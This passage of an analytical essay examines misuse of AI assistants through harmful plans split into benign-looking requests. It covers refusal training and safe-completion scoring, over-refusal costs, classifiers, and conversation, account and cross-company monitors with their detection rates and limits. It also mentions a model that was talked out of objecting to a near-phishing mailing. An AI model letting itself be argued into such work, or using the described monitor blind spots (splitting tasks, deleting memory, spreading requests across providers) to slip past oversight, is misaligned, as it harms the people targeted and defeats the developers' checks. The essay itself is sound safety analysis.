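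The model doesn't know $H$ either, because it can't tell which plan, if any, the part belongs to. Linder and colleagues suggest listing several harmful actions that a response could plausibly support, then taking the average or the worst case. This is practical for a request with a few recognisable misuses, but there is no such list for fixing an ordinary bug. Neither method can separate a bug in a harmful plan's program from anybody else's. The expected harm averaged over everything people do with bug fixes is presumably tiny, so the model should always help, while in the worst case the program belongs to some catastrophic plan, so the model should never fix a bug.

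Always helping is almost certainly the better policy for bug fixes, because it benefits honest programmers so much. But a model that adopts this policy will sometimes help harmful plans. A sufficiently thoughtful model could predict that a few of its next million bug fixes would serve harmful ends, but not which ones. The policy view therefore gives an aligned model a good reason to help without knowing the asker's intent, at least with work this common and useful.

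### Policies for split tasks

Askell and Carlsmith write that thinking about broad policies instead of individual responses can also help Claude when users try to split a harmful task into "more innocuous-seeming chunks". They don't explain how, but there are at least two plausible ways.

One reason to follow a settled policy is consistency. A person whose request is refused in one conversation can try again in another, as one of the users in the Talos logs did successfully. If the model decides afresh each time, small differences in wording or tone may lead it to agree on the second attempt. Under a settled policy, it would give the same answer both times.

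The other is that a policy can take account of what senders are likely to want next. In a single conversation, telling someone how to remove a label looks trivial. If the assistant considers everyone who might ask during contest week, it may realise that some of them have jars of supermarket jam, and that for them the answer does more than it appears to. This should raise its estimate of $u$. This only works if the assistant recognises the trick, so it helps with borderline requests like the one about labels but not with the drawing.

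A developer who understands a plan can also choose which part to restrict. Suppose every cheat needs a drawing, a recipe card and a clean jar. During the contest, 2,000 honest people ask for drawings, 3,000 for recipe cards and 60 for help removing jar labels. Refusing to help with labels would obstruct the same cheats as refusing to help with drawings, and would turn away far fewer honest people. In this case, though, it wouldn't stop the cheats, because they would soon try warm water, which removes most labels. Wybitul proposes that experts assess components of dangerous subjects in much this way, by how often each one enables harmless and harmful uses, but concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into concepts that are all indispensable for harmless work, so that restricting any of them would obstruct that work too.

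Linder and colleagues are more cautious than Askell and Carlsmith about how much a policy for individual requests can achieve. They call their own framework "necessary but not sufficient" because several requests that each contribute little can together produce a powerful attack. A company that evaluated each request in isolation would miss this, they say, even if it knew which requests came from the same person. They want controls that evaluate requests together.

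The constitution's claim is therefore correct but modest, since choosing a policy for all askers helps with pieces of a harmful plan that only seem innocuous. When a careful observer would judge a piece harmless, the same reasoning usually favors helping, because nearly all of the thousand imagined askers are honest. Even the absolute prohibitions don't cover these cases. Askell and Carlsmith intend them for cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action is of a forbidden kind, and they acknowledge that Claude could unknowingly contribute to an outcome as bad as a global pandemic without violating any of them.

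### Relying on other safeguards

Askell and Carlsmith also reassure readers that Claude "is not the only safeguard against misuse". This is accurate as a description. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists measures that range from altering prompts to blocking accounts, and Anthropic's *building safeguards for claude* describes human reviewers and separate classifiers, which are versions of Claude that look for particular kinds of policy violation. For Claude Fable 5, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. In the rule, using the weaker model lowers $u$ for the malicious sender and preserves part of $b$ for the honest one.

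Other safeguards can also justify a less cautious model. If they would stop a harmful plan with probability $d$ after the model has helped, the expected harm falls to $p \times u \times (1 - d) \times H$. When the harm is 500,000 units and the other figures are as in the first example, the expected harm per sender is 5 units, and a model acting alone should decline. If other safeguards would stop nine in ten such plans, the expected harm falls to 0.5 units, and the model should answer. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to give safe, helpful answers to ambiguous requests more often. It found 45% fewer unnecessary refusals and says it kept strong safeguards against truly harmful content.

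The argument depends on $d$ being high for the specific request, which an average over all misuse does not show. A classifier for dangerous biology may catch a dual-use question that the model answered too generously, but it will not flag a request for a drawing, a translation or an ordinary bug fix. A safeguard that has only the same text as the model has no more evidence of a hidden purpose, so $d$ may be close to zero when the purpose is strictly hidden. In that case, a model that answered more freely because of the safeguard would be relying on a check that almost never works.

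Another risk is that each party relies on the others to prevent misuse. A company that builds a companion app may assume that Claude will refuse anything improper, while Claude responds as if the company has vetted its users and advertising. In the case of the Chinese dating apps, the company itself was running the deception, but Anthropic could still act as a check because it could compare thousands of conversations.

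## What refusal training and safe-completion address

A good policy for all askers only helps if the developer can get a model to follow it. For years, developers did this mainly through refusal training, which rewards a model for declining some requests and complying with others. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI became dissatisfied with this method and what the company replaced it with.

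Refusal training treats every request as either safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones outright. This works well when people are open about wanting to do harm. But it teaches the model much more about when to refuse than about what makes an answer dangerous, so the model has to rely on how the request sounds.

Yuan and colleagues show the result with o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. They asked it a technical question about setting off fireworks, in two wordings that called for the same information. In its written reasoning, o3 treated one wording as a design problem, and it answered in full. It treated the other, which sounded slightly more sinister, as a request for weapon instructions and refused without offering anything else. The two responses are hard to defend together, since the information would be equally dangerous either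 way. Linder and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in how models handle requests about computer security.

At the jam contest, an assistant with this training might tell one person what judges look for in an entry but refuse to tell another how judges detect cheating. Both people are asking for the same list of signs, and the second may well be a new steward learning the job.

Yuan and colleagues point out that most high-risk questions in biology could come from a legitimate researcher. If a model can only answer fully or refuse, a developer deciding how often it should refuse must either turn away many students and scientists or let through some detailed answers that could help someone cause harm.

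### How safe-completion works

OpenAI introduced safe-completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. With this method, developers reward the model for giving an answer that is both safe and useful, instead of for classifying the request correctly.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples. The developers take a safety-related request, attach OpenAI's written policy for that kind of subject, and have a reasoning model consult the policy before it answers. Another model discards any unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and train the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown the text.

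The examples teach three ways of responding:

- The model answers directly when the request is harmless.
- It gives a safe completion when the subject is restricted but not forbidden. This means staying at a general level and leaving out details that somebody could act on.
- It refuses and redirects when it cannot safely meet any part of the request. It briefly explains why and suggests something else it could do.

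The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. Two other models do the scoring. One gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 means that it clearly or severely violates it. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the person asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

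$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose the jam contest has a policy against coaching people to fool the judges, and a contestant asks how judges spot shop-bought jam. Here are three possible answers, with invented scores:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every sign the judges check and how to disguise it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Says that judges compare texture and colour, and offers help with making a better jam | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

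Under refusal training, the best answer would be the first if the contestant seemed honest and the second if the contestant seemed dishonest, but never the third. Under safe-completion, the third answer is clearly the best, and the model doesn't have to guess whether the contestant is honest.

Multiplying the scores prevents a completely unsafe answer from making up for its danger by being useful. Even if it is perfectly helpful, it gets 0, whereas adding the scores would give it 1. But an answer that breaks the policy slightly can still score well. With $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, it would get 0.72 and beat the third answer in the table. Yuan and colleagues say the goal is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Whether training achieves that must depend partly on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

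OpenAI also rewrote the wrongdoing policy that the safety score relies on. The old test was whether a request sought advice or instructions for doing something wrong, or looked too much like one that did. The new test is whether the answer amounts to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. Someone who asks how car thieves work can therefore get an overview of well-known methods, but not a usable procedure.

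This threshold is close to a measure of how much uplift an answer gives. Intent still matters under the policy, since a model should politely decline if the user says they want to hurt someone, even if it would give anyone else the same information.

### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the first, they trained two models in the same way except for the safety method, so any difference between them should come from that method. In the second, they compared two models OpenAI had released, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The second comparison is more realistic, but those models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

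They tested all four models on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts about safety-related subjects, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 Thinking gave a larger share of safe answers than o3 in every group, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion also improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The new method therefore seems to explain at least part of the dual-use gain, but much of the gain on malicious prompts may have come from other improvements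 in GPT-5.

The two models in the controlled comparison differed most in helpfulness on malicious prompts, where safe-completion raised the average rating by more than a point. The rating covered only safe answers, so the increase does not reflect harmful help. A flat refusal scores 1, and a refusal that adds a warning or suggests a lawful alternative scores higher.

The researchers ran a separate test on 620 biology prompts. For most of these, a fully detailed answer could have been very useful to someone planning harm, while others only looked risky. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so these percentages understate how much better it did. In the controlled pair, the two methods were about equally safe on these prompts, and safe-completion was more helpful by roughly half a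 point.

Because models did all of this grading, Yuan and colleagues also had people compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged safety for themselves and didn't see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
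|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The number of answers that reviewers put in the worst safety category fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's staff designed these tests of their own method, but outside reviewers without the policy largely agreed with the automatic grader, which is reassuring. Safe-completion seems to be a better way to handle dual-use questions.

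### Why a benign part earns full marks

The two scoring models take the prompt and the final answer as input. If a contestant asks for a drawing of a damson branch, a good drawing might score $h = 0.95$ for helpfulness and $s = 1$ for safety, giving a reward of 0.95. The reward is the same whether the jar will hold homemade or supermarket jam. A refusal would also score $s = 1$, but with $h = 0.1$ its reward would be only 0.10. Training therefore pushes the model to make the drawing and to make it well.

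None of the scores is mistaken. The drawing is, in a sense, meaningful facilitation for a cheat who lacks only a label, but the grader can't see that.

A better-informed grader would make little difference here. Suppose the organisers later find out who cheated and tell the grader, which then gives $s = 0$ to every drawing made for a cheat. With 100 cheats among 4,000 contestants, a drawing scores 0.95 in 97.5% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of about 0.93. Refusing still scores 0.10. Because the requests all read the same, the model can only learn which response scores higher on average, so it will keep drawing. Refusing would score higher only if roughly nine in ten of the people asking were cheats.

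This is the right result for a jam contest, but it might be wrong if the harm were catastrophic, because the safety score can't go below 0. A drawing that helped somebody win a ribbon unfairly and code that helped somebody kill thousands would both score 0. Under the rule that multiplies the chance of harm by its size, one malicious asker in a million can be reason enough to refuse, but an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't give one asker that much weight. The problem is small for openly dangerous answers, which the policy can mark down no matter who asks, but larger for work whose danger appears only afterwards.

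The tests can't detect this kind of help either. The grader classified each prompt from its text alone, so it would label a harmless-looking part of a harmful plan as benign and count a full answer as a success. The sample also contained only prompts about safety-related subjects, which probably excluded most ordinary bug fixes and all requests for pictures of fruit. The 9-point gain on dual-use prompts is therefore not evidence about intent-blind assistance.

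Yuan and colleagues say that safe-completion can reduce harmful answers "even when the user's intent is unclear". Like any partial answer, safe-completion works only if the full answer would itself be dangerous, as in the fireworks case. When someone asks for help with a harmless part of a harmful plan, their intent may not even seem unclear, because an innocent explanation fits the request perfectly.

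Safe-completion can still obstruct a plan with benign parts if the plan also needs a dual-use part that is hard to find elsewhere, such as a technical procedure. It does not obstruct a plan made up entirely of ordinary work.

### Classifiers that read one exchange

Developers often add a second safeguard outside the model, a classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one such system. The researchers wrote down which kinds of content to allow and which to restrict, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checked the user's message, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop the model partway through.

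*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later version that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier output classifier judged replies in isolation, and some people found ways to make harmful replies look innocent. The later version also saves money by running a cheap check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.

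A question and a reply can each look harmless but be dangerous together, just as the pages in the birthday-cake example revealed the danger only in combination. This is a small version of the hidden-purpose problem, and the newer classifier can detect it because it reads the question and the reply together. But the classifier still checks for restricted content within one conversation, and a benign part of a harmful plan contains none.

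These classifiers are more useful against excuses. In the Tubely case from the Talos logs, the model recognised that a mass mailing was close to phishing, then let the operator talk it out of its objection. A separate classifier takes no part in such an argument and isn't already committed to helping, so one trained to recognise that kind of mailing might have flagged the work whatever the operator claimed about the recipients. It could also catch some purposes that the model had overlooked, but not ones that were strictly hidden.

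OpenAI has openly divided the work between the model and other safeguards for one kind of request. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or reformat text that a user supplies, even if the model should not have written that text itself. The reasoning was that the user already has the text and that many other tools can do the same job. OpenAI reserved the right to block particular requests or watch for unusual activity, but kept these precautions out of the Spec, partly because "the model will often not have sufficient context at its disposal". That is a frank admission that good instructions to a model can't settle every question about misuse. (Monitors that keep a record across conversations have more to go on.)

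### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition has five main headings: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care.

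日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the revised Model Spec with the August edition and shows that the heading on harm replaces one called "Stay in bounds". The new name suggests a broader duty than following a list of prohibitions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that duty as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The value of care also covers people other than the user, including those who appear in the work and those who later rely on it.

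The duty to avoid foreseeable harm seems most naturally to cover only what the model can foresee about the request in front of it. On that reading, helping with a benign part of a harmful plan doesn't breach the duty. If the duty also covered the harm a model can predict from all its bug fixes taken together, the model could hardly do any work.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, lists the new edition's three categories of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Intent-blind help doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because nobody outside the conversation has interfered, the model has done its job well, and the instruction itself is harmless. Expanding "harmful instructions" to include any instruction that leads to harm wouldn't solve the problem, since the model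 still couldn't tell which instructions those were.

Mowshowitz found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its most serious prohibitions unchanged. The new edition adds a warning that the model must not get around restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly. This could matter when one model assigns tasks to others. The warning forbids a model that knows the whole plan from passing on parts of it to avoid a rule, but it gives the model that receives a part no extra information.

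The largest addition on this subject is a section called "Consider context carefully". It covers earlier conversations, stored memories, search results, files and the output of other tools. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should use such material when it is relevant, in proportion, and with respect for the user's privacy and control. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred.

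Most of this guidance is about serving users better. In one example from the new Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding, because ordering the cake straight away would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight.

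The same guidance could sometimes help a model notice a harmful purpose. Suppose a contestant tells the assistant in March that they plan to enter supermarket jam, then asks for a label in August. If the assistant remembers the March conversation, the purpose is no longer hidden, and a careful assistant would connect the request to the plan. But if the contestant said in March only that the supermarket's damson jam was excellent, this would be weak evidence that they mean to cheat. An assistant that followed the Spec would presumably distinguish this from a stated plan and make the label, which protects the many honest people who like supermarket jam but occasionally protects a cheat too.

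Respecting users' control over their data limits this use of memory. People have good reasons to want old conversations deleted or ignored, but a product that allows this also lets someone with a harmful plan remove the evidence of it.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a half-remembered remark that might or might not reveal a bad purpose would have been more useful here. The Spec is also a statement of aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, by the company's own account, current models still fall short of the document in places, and that researchers there are trying out other training methods to close the gap.

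### The cost of refusing more

Developers could respond by making their models refuse more often. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short account of the research for general readers, concedes that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". But more refusals make a model less helpful, and there are some measurements of this loss.

OpenAI's controlled comparison tested refusal training against safe-completion on otherwise matched models. The refusal-trained model was less helpful and about equally safe, so refusal training was making people worse off without protecting anyone much better.

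Anthropic's classifiers provide a more direct measure of wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 system made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of real traffic. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the newer system refused 0.05%. Most of these refusals were presumably false positives, since most real traffic is harmless.

Whether blocking 500 innocent exchanges in a million is justified depends on how much harm the classifier stops. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are dangerous and the newer classifier catches nine. It then blocks about 55 innocent exchanges for every dangerous one. That seems well justified if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but clearly not if it is a dishonest jam label.

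The rate is this low partly because the classifiers target a narrow range of content that honest people seldom need. We shouldn't expect the same rate from a classifier meant to stop the benign parts of harmful plans. If a tenth of the million exchanges are programming requests, and a few of those serve harmful plans without any sign of it, a classifier can't distinguish those few from the rest. To stop nine in ten of them, it would have to block about nine in ten of all programming requests, or about 90,000 requests instead of 500. These would include requests from programmers trying to fix the security holes that criminals use.

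## What tracking a conversation or an account can detect

A monitor that reads more than one exchange might do better than these classifiers. It could read the whole conversation, everything an account has sent, the traffic of all a company's users, or information that several companies have pooled. The total variation bound also applies to these longer records, but a longer record can't make honest and malicious people harder to tell apart, because a monitor can ignore what it doesn't need.

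Researchers often measure how well a monitor separates harmful items from harmless ones by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful items it catches against the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The AUC equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a monitor at the jam contest scores two cheats at 7 and 4, and three honest contestants at 5, 3 and 2. The cheat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a cheat and an honest contestant, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

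### One message and one conversation

A monitor that sees a single message can detect a purpose only if the message contains some trace of it. In 2025 Brown and colleagues tested whether monitors could distinguish benign-looking parts of the harmful questions in their benchmark from parts of questions on related subjects that models answer freely. Llama Guard, a small downloadable classifier, had an AUC of only 0.60 on these messages. Training it on a fifth of them raised its AUC to 0.76.

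The messages were of the same kind as before, so the parts must have carried traces that the untrained classifier missed. Even after training, the classifier ranked the wrong message as more suspicious in about a quarter of pairs. The messages were also technical questions on subjects such as biology, and a request for a drawing of a damson branch would presumably have given the classifier much less to learn from.

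A conversation adds whatever the person, the files and the tools have revealed so far. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this helps. They started from 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones that other researchers had written as series of requests. An AI model played an agent carrying out each task and made up the results of the agent's tools. Monitors then rated how suspicious each step was, from 1 to 10. The table compares three monitors built on the same model, each limited to wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

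| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUC | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% |
| The whole conversation so far | The purpose of the requests taken together | 0.960 | 96% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because both monitors judged the same thing. Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of harmful conversations missed from 22% to 6%.

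This is a large improvement, but mostly for detecting purposes that became visible. In nearly all the harmful conversations, a rater could identify the message where the agent first committed to something harmful, such as sending an email to trick people out of their passwords. This is probably why even the monitor that read one message at a time did so well, and it would have had no such message to find if every step had been benign.

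Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the plan was complete. The monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations raised a well-timed flag in only 17% of them, and the best monitor in the study did so in about half. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A company that acted on them would often interrupt someone who had not yet done anything wrong. In another test, the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations, although the refusal had already prevented the harm.

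Reading long conversations with a second language model takes a lot of time and computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a monitor that needs less computation because it reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The monitor keeps a small running summary of the conversation, so its score for each new word also reflects earlier messages. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations about computer security. When they set it to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text. Running the new monitor on its own processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

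The two monitors differed in their training as well as in what they read, so this comparison doesn't show how much the earlier messages contributed. Activations also can't reveal a purpose that is missing from the text, because the model computes them from its context.

### One account

An account's history can connect requests that never shared a conversation. Suppose a contestant asks on Monday which supermarket's damson jam looks most homemade, and on Tuesday starts a new conversation to ask for a label. Neither conversation is alarming, but a monitor that reads both has some reason to suspect cheating. Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that works in this way:

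1. A trained classifier scores each message for suspicion.
2. The monitor stores the user's most suspicious messages, up to a limit of 30, whichever conversation they came from.
3. When a new message arrives, a language model reads the stored messages together, starting with the most suspicious, and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful.
4. If the language model decides that the user is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

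Brown and colleagues tested the record on simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 messages. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the record raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3, a general model almost nine times as large, it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. They attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to learn from material it is shown. Newer models are far more capable than either, so they might gain more from the same record.

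The record also improved precision, the share of flags that are right. But precision fell, with or without the record, when harmful messages were a small share of what a user sent. The monitor also chooses what to store by how suspicious each message looks alone, so it is better suited to detecting a plan with a few suspicious parts than one made up entirely of benign parts.

Anthropic uses a method that doesn't depend on this choice. For cyber misuse and for agents that operate computers, it summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account. The company says this reveals behaviour that might look like a violation "only in aggregate". A summary can include an innocent-looking request that a suspicion score would have missed, but it can also leave out the only detail that reveals the user's purpose.

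If a contestant has only ever asked the assistant for a jar label, some homework help and a soup recipe, the account's full history reveals no more than the label request alone. An account's history can also mix many people's purposes, because a company that builds a companion app may send thousands of customers' messages through a single account. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes an analyst who makes a related point about OpenAI's identity checks for business customers, which verify the organisation but not its individual users.

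### All of a company's users

Comparing accounts can reveal plans that involve several people, or one person doing the same thing many times. Thirty contestants might each ask for a label naming the same orchard. Each request is ordinary on its own, but if the orchard doesn't exist, thirty of them suggest organised fraud.

No monitor can reread every past conversation each time somebody sends a message. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by sorting requests into groups as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. Most requests don't reach this last stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no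 extra delay.

The researchers mixed harmful projects into harmless traffic and compared their new system with an ordinary monitor. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught 81 to 87% of the harmful projects and wrongly flagged 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, and both had a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The new system also caught misuse about 30% earlier in a project, which matters because a company can't withdraw help it has already given.

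Its flagging rate kept rising as related activity built up across separate sessions, but within a single conversation the rate rose at first and then levelled off. This suggests that other accounts can supply evidence that a longer conversation would not. But the researchers say the method helps when the parts of a plan leave enough repeated, related evidence for the system to group them. Thirty labels for an imaginary orchard would leave enough, but a cheat's single request for a picture of a damson branch would be hard to tell apart from several thousand honest requests for pictures of fruit.

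Honest people also act alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on copying a model by collecting its answers, gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. It also gives a limit on detection. If a harmless group that looks exactly like a malicious one appears in a given week with probability $\pi$, and the company accepts a false alarm in at most a share $\alpha$ of innocent weeks, no monitor can detect malicious groups with probability above $\alpha / \pi$.

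If a school cookery class looks just like the orchard fraud in one week out of five, and the company accepts a false alarm in one week out of a hundred, it can detect at most 5% of such frauds. A monitor that caught half of them would also flag the class in half of the weeks when it looks like the fraud, raising a false alarm in at least one innocent week in ten. To catch more frauds without more false alarms, the company has to find a difference between the fraud and the class, such as whether the orchard exists.

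Anthropic looks for such differences partly by comparing unusual activity, like a sudden spike in an account's use, with typical patterns, and by checking its own data against outside sources. It also has a tool that shows what people use Claude for by grouping conversations into broad topics, while protecting their privacy. When an investigation succeeds, the company can act against a whole group of accounts at once, as OpenAI did in August 2026 against the accounts behind the Russian campaign with the fake think tank (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

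Outsiders can't say how well these systems work. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested publicly available monitoring products but not the in-house monitors of companies such as Anthropic, which its researchers couldn't access. It notes that no public evaluation of those monitors existed. The detection rates above come from research prototypes on simulated traffic, and a company's own system could be much better or worse.

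### Several companies

A person may use one company's assistant at work and another's at home, in which case neither company has a full record of what that person has asked. This gap matters because Jones and colleagues found that people can combine the work of several models. If the companies shared their records, they might notice that the same person had asked one assistant about supermarket jam and the other for a label.

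AI companies already share some information about misuse, but mostly after one of them has found something. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That can help another company look for a known group. It doesn't help when each company has seen only ordinary requests, because none has a reason to contact the others. To find such plans, companies would have to pool the records of people whom nobody suspects.

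Banks already do something similar with linked transactions. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. If it knows that one person is behind several smaller deposits on the same day, it must add them together, so three deposits of 4,000 dollars lead to a report. European law similarly treats linked operations as one when deciding whether a business must check a customer's identity. Banks send their reports to a government agency, which can compare reports from different banks, and the customer can usually keep using the account. AI companies could likewise use reports to prompt a closer look rather than an immediate ban. But they couldn't add up a label, a recipe card and a clean jar and compare the total with a threshold, as a bank does with deposits. The significance of those items depends on the plan the company is trying to discover.

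### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people with harmful plans. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, which is better than the prototypes above managed. The result is:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

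Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. The monitor makes few mistakes about any particular account, but there are so many innocent accounts that its mistakes far outnumber its successes. In general, if a share $\pi$ of accounts is malicious, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

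For half of its flags to be right, the monitor could flag only 90 innocent accounts, or about one in 11,000. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one harmful item with one harmless item, however rare harmful items are. A false-positive rate of 10%, as in the study of conversations, would be unusable here because the monitor would flag almost 100,000 innocent accounts to catch 90 malicious ones.

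The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the mix of accounts as on the monitor. Suppose the company applies the same monitor only to 10,000 accounts that ask about a sensitive subject, and 50 of these are malicious. The monitor would then flag 45 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. A company can narrow its monitoring this way for subjects it has recognised as dangerous, but not for bug fixes or label designs, because asking for these doesn't place someone in a small, suspicious group.

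### What human reviewers can do

With so many false alarms, a company can't reasonably ban everyone its monitor flags, but it can have people check the flags first. At half an hour each, reviewing the 10,089 accounts would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. A company with a thousand times as many accounts would need about 3,000 reviewers.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirmed 90% of the flagged malicious accounts and wrongly confirmed 2% of the flagged innocent ones, they would confirm 81 malicious accounts and 200 innocent ones. The review would clear almost 9,800 innocent people, but most of the confirmed accounts would still be innocent.

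The 2% may also be optimistic. A reviewer can easily clear someone if the monitor misread a joke or mistook a novel for a confession. But when a purpose is hidden, a reviewer learns no more from the text than the monitor did, so reviewers help mainly by looking for new evidence, such as by searching for the orchard, following up a tip from outside, or asking the person for documents. That takes much longer than half an hour, so a company can do it for only a few accounts.

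Reviewers can also choose a response that does little harm if they are wrong, such as a warning. Some automatic responses are mild too. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when monitors detected signs of suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI routed the high-risk traffic to a less capable model. An honest programmer loses much less by getting a somewhat weaker answer than by losing the account. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer.

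Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures show little about hidden purposes because they cover every kind of violation. For example, Anthropic may ban an account simply because someone created it in a country where Claude isn't available, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

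They don't give the rate of false positives either. Anthropic reversed about one ban for every nine or ten appeals, which was only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, since some innocent people probably never appealed. It is probably lower than the share among appeals, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. An appeal gives an innocent person a chance to supply information that the monitor lacked, but only after the ban, when someone whose work depended on the account has already had to stop.

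### Verified access for professionals

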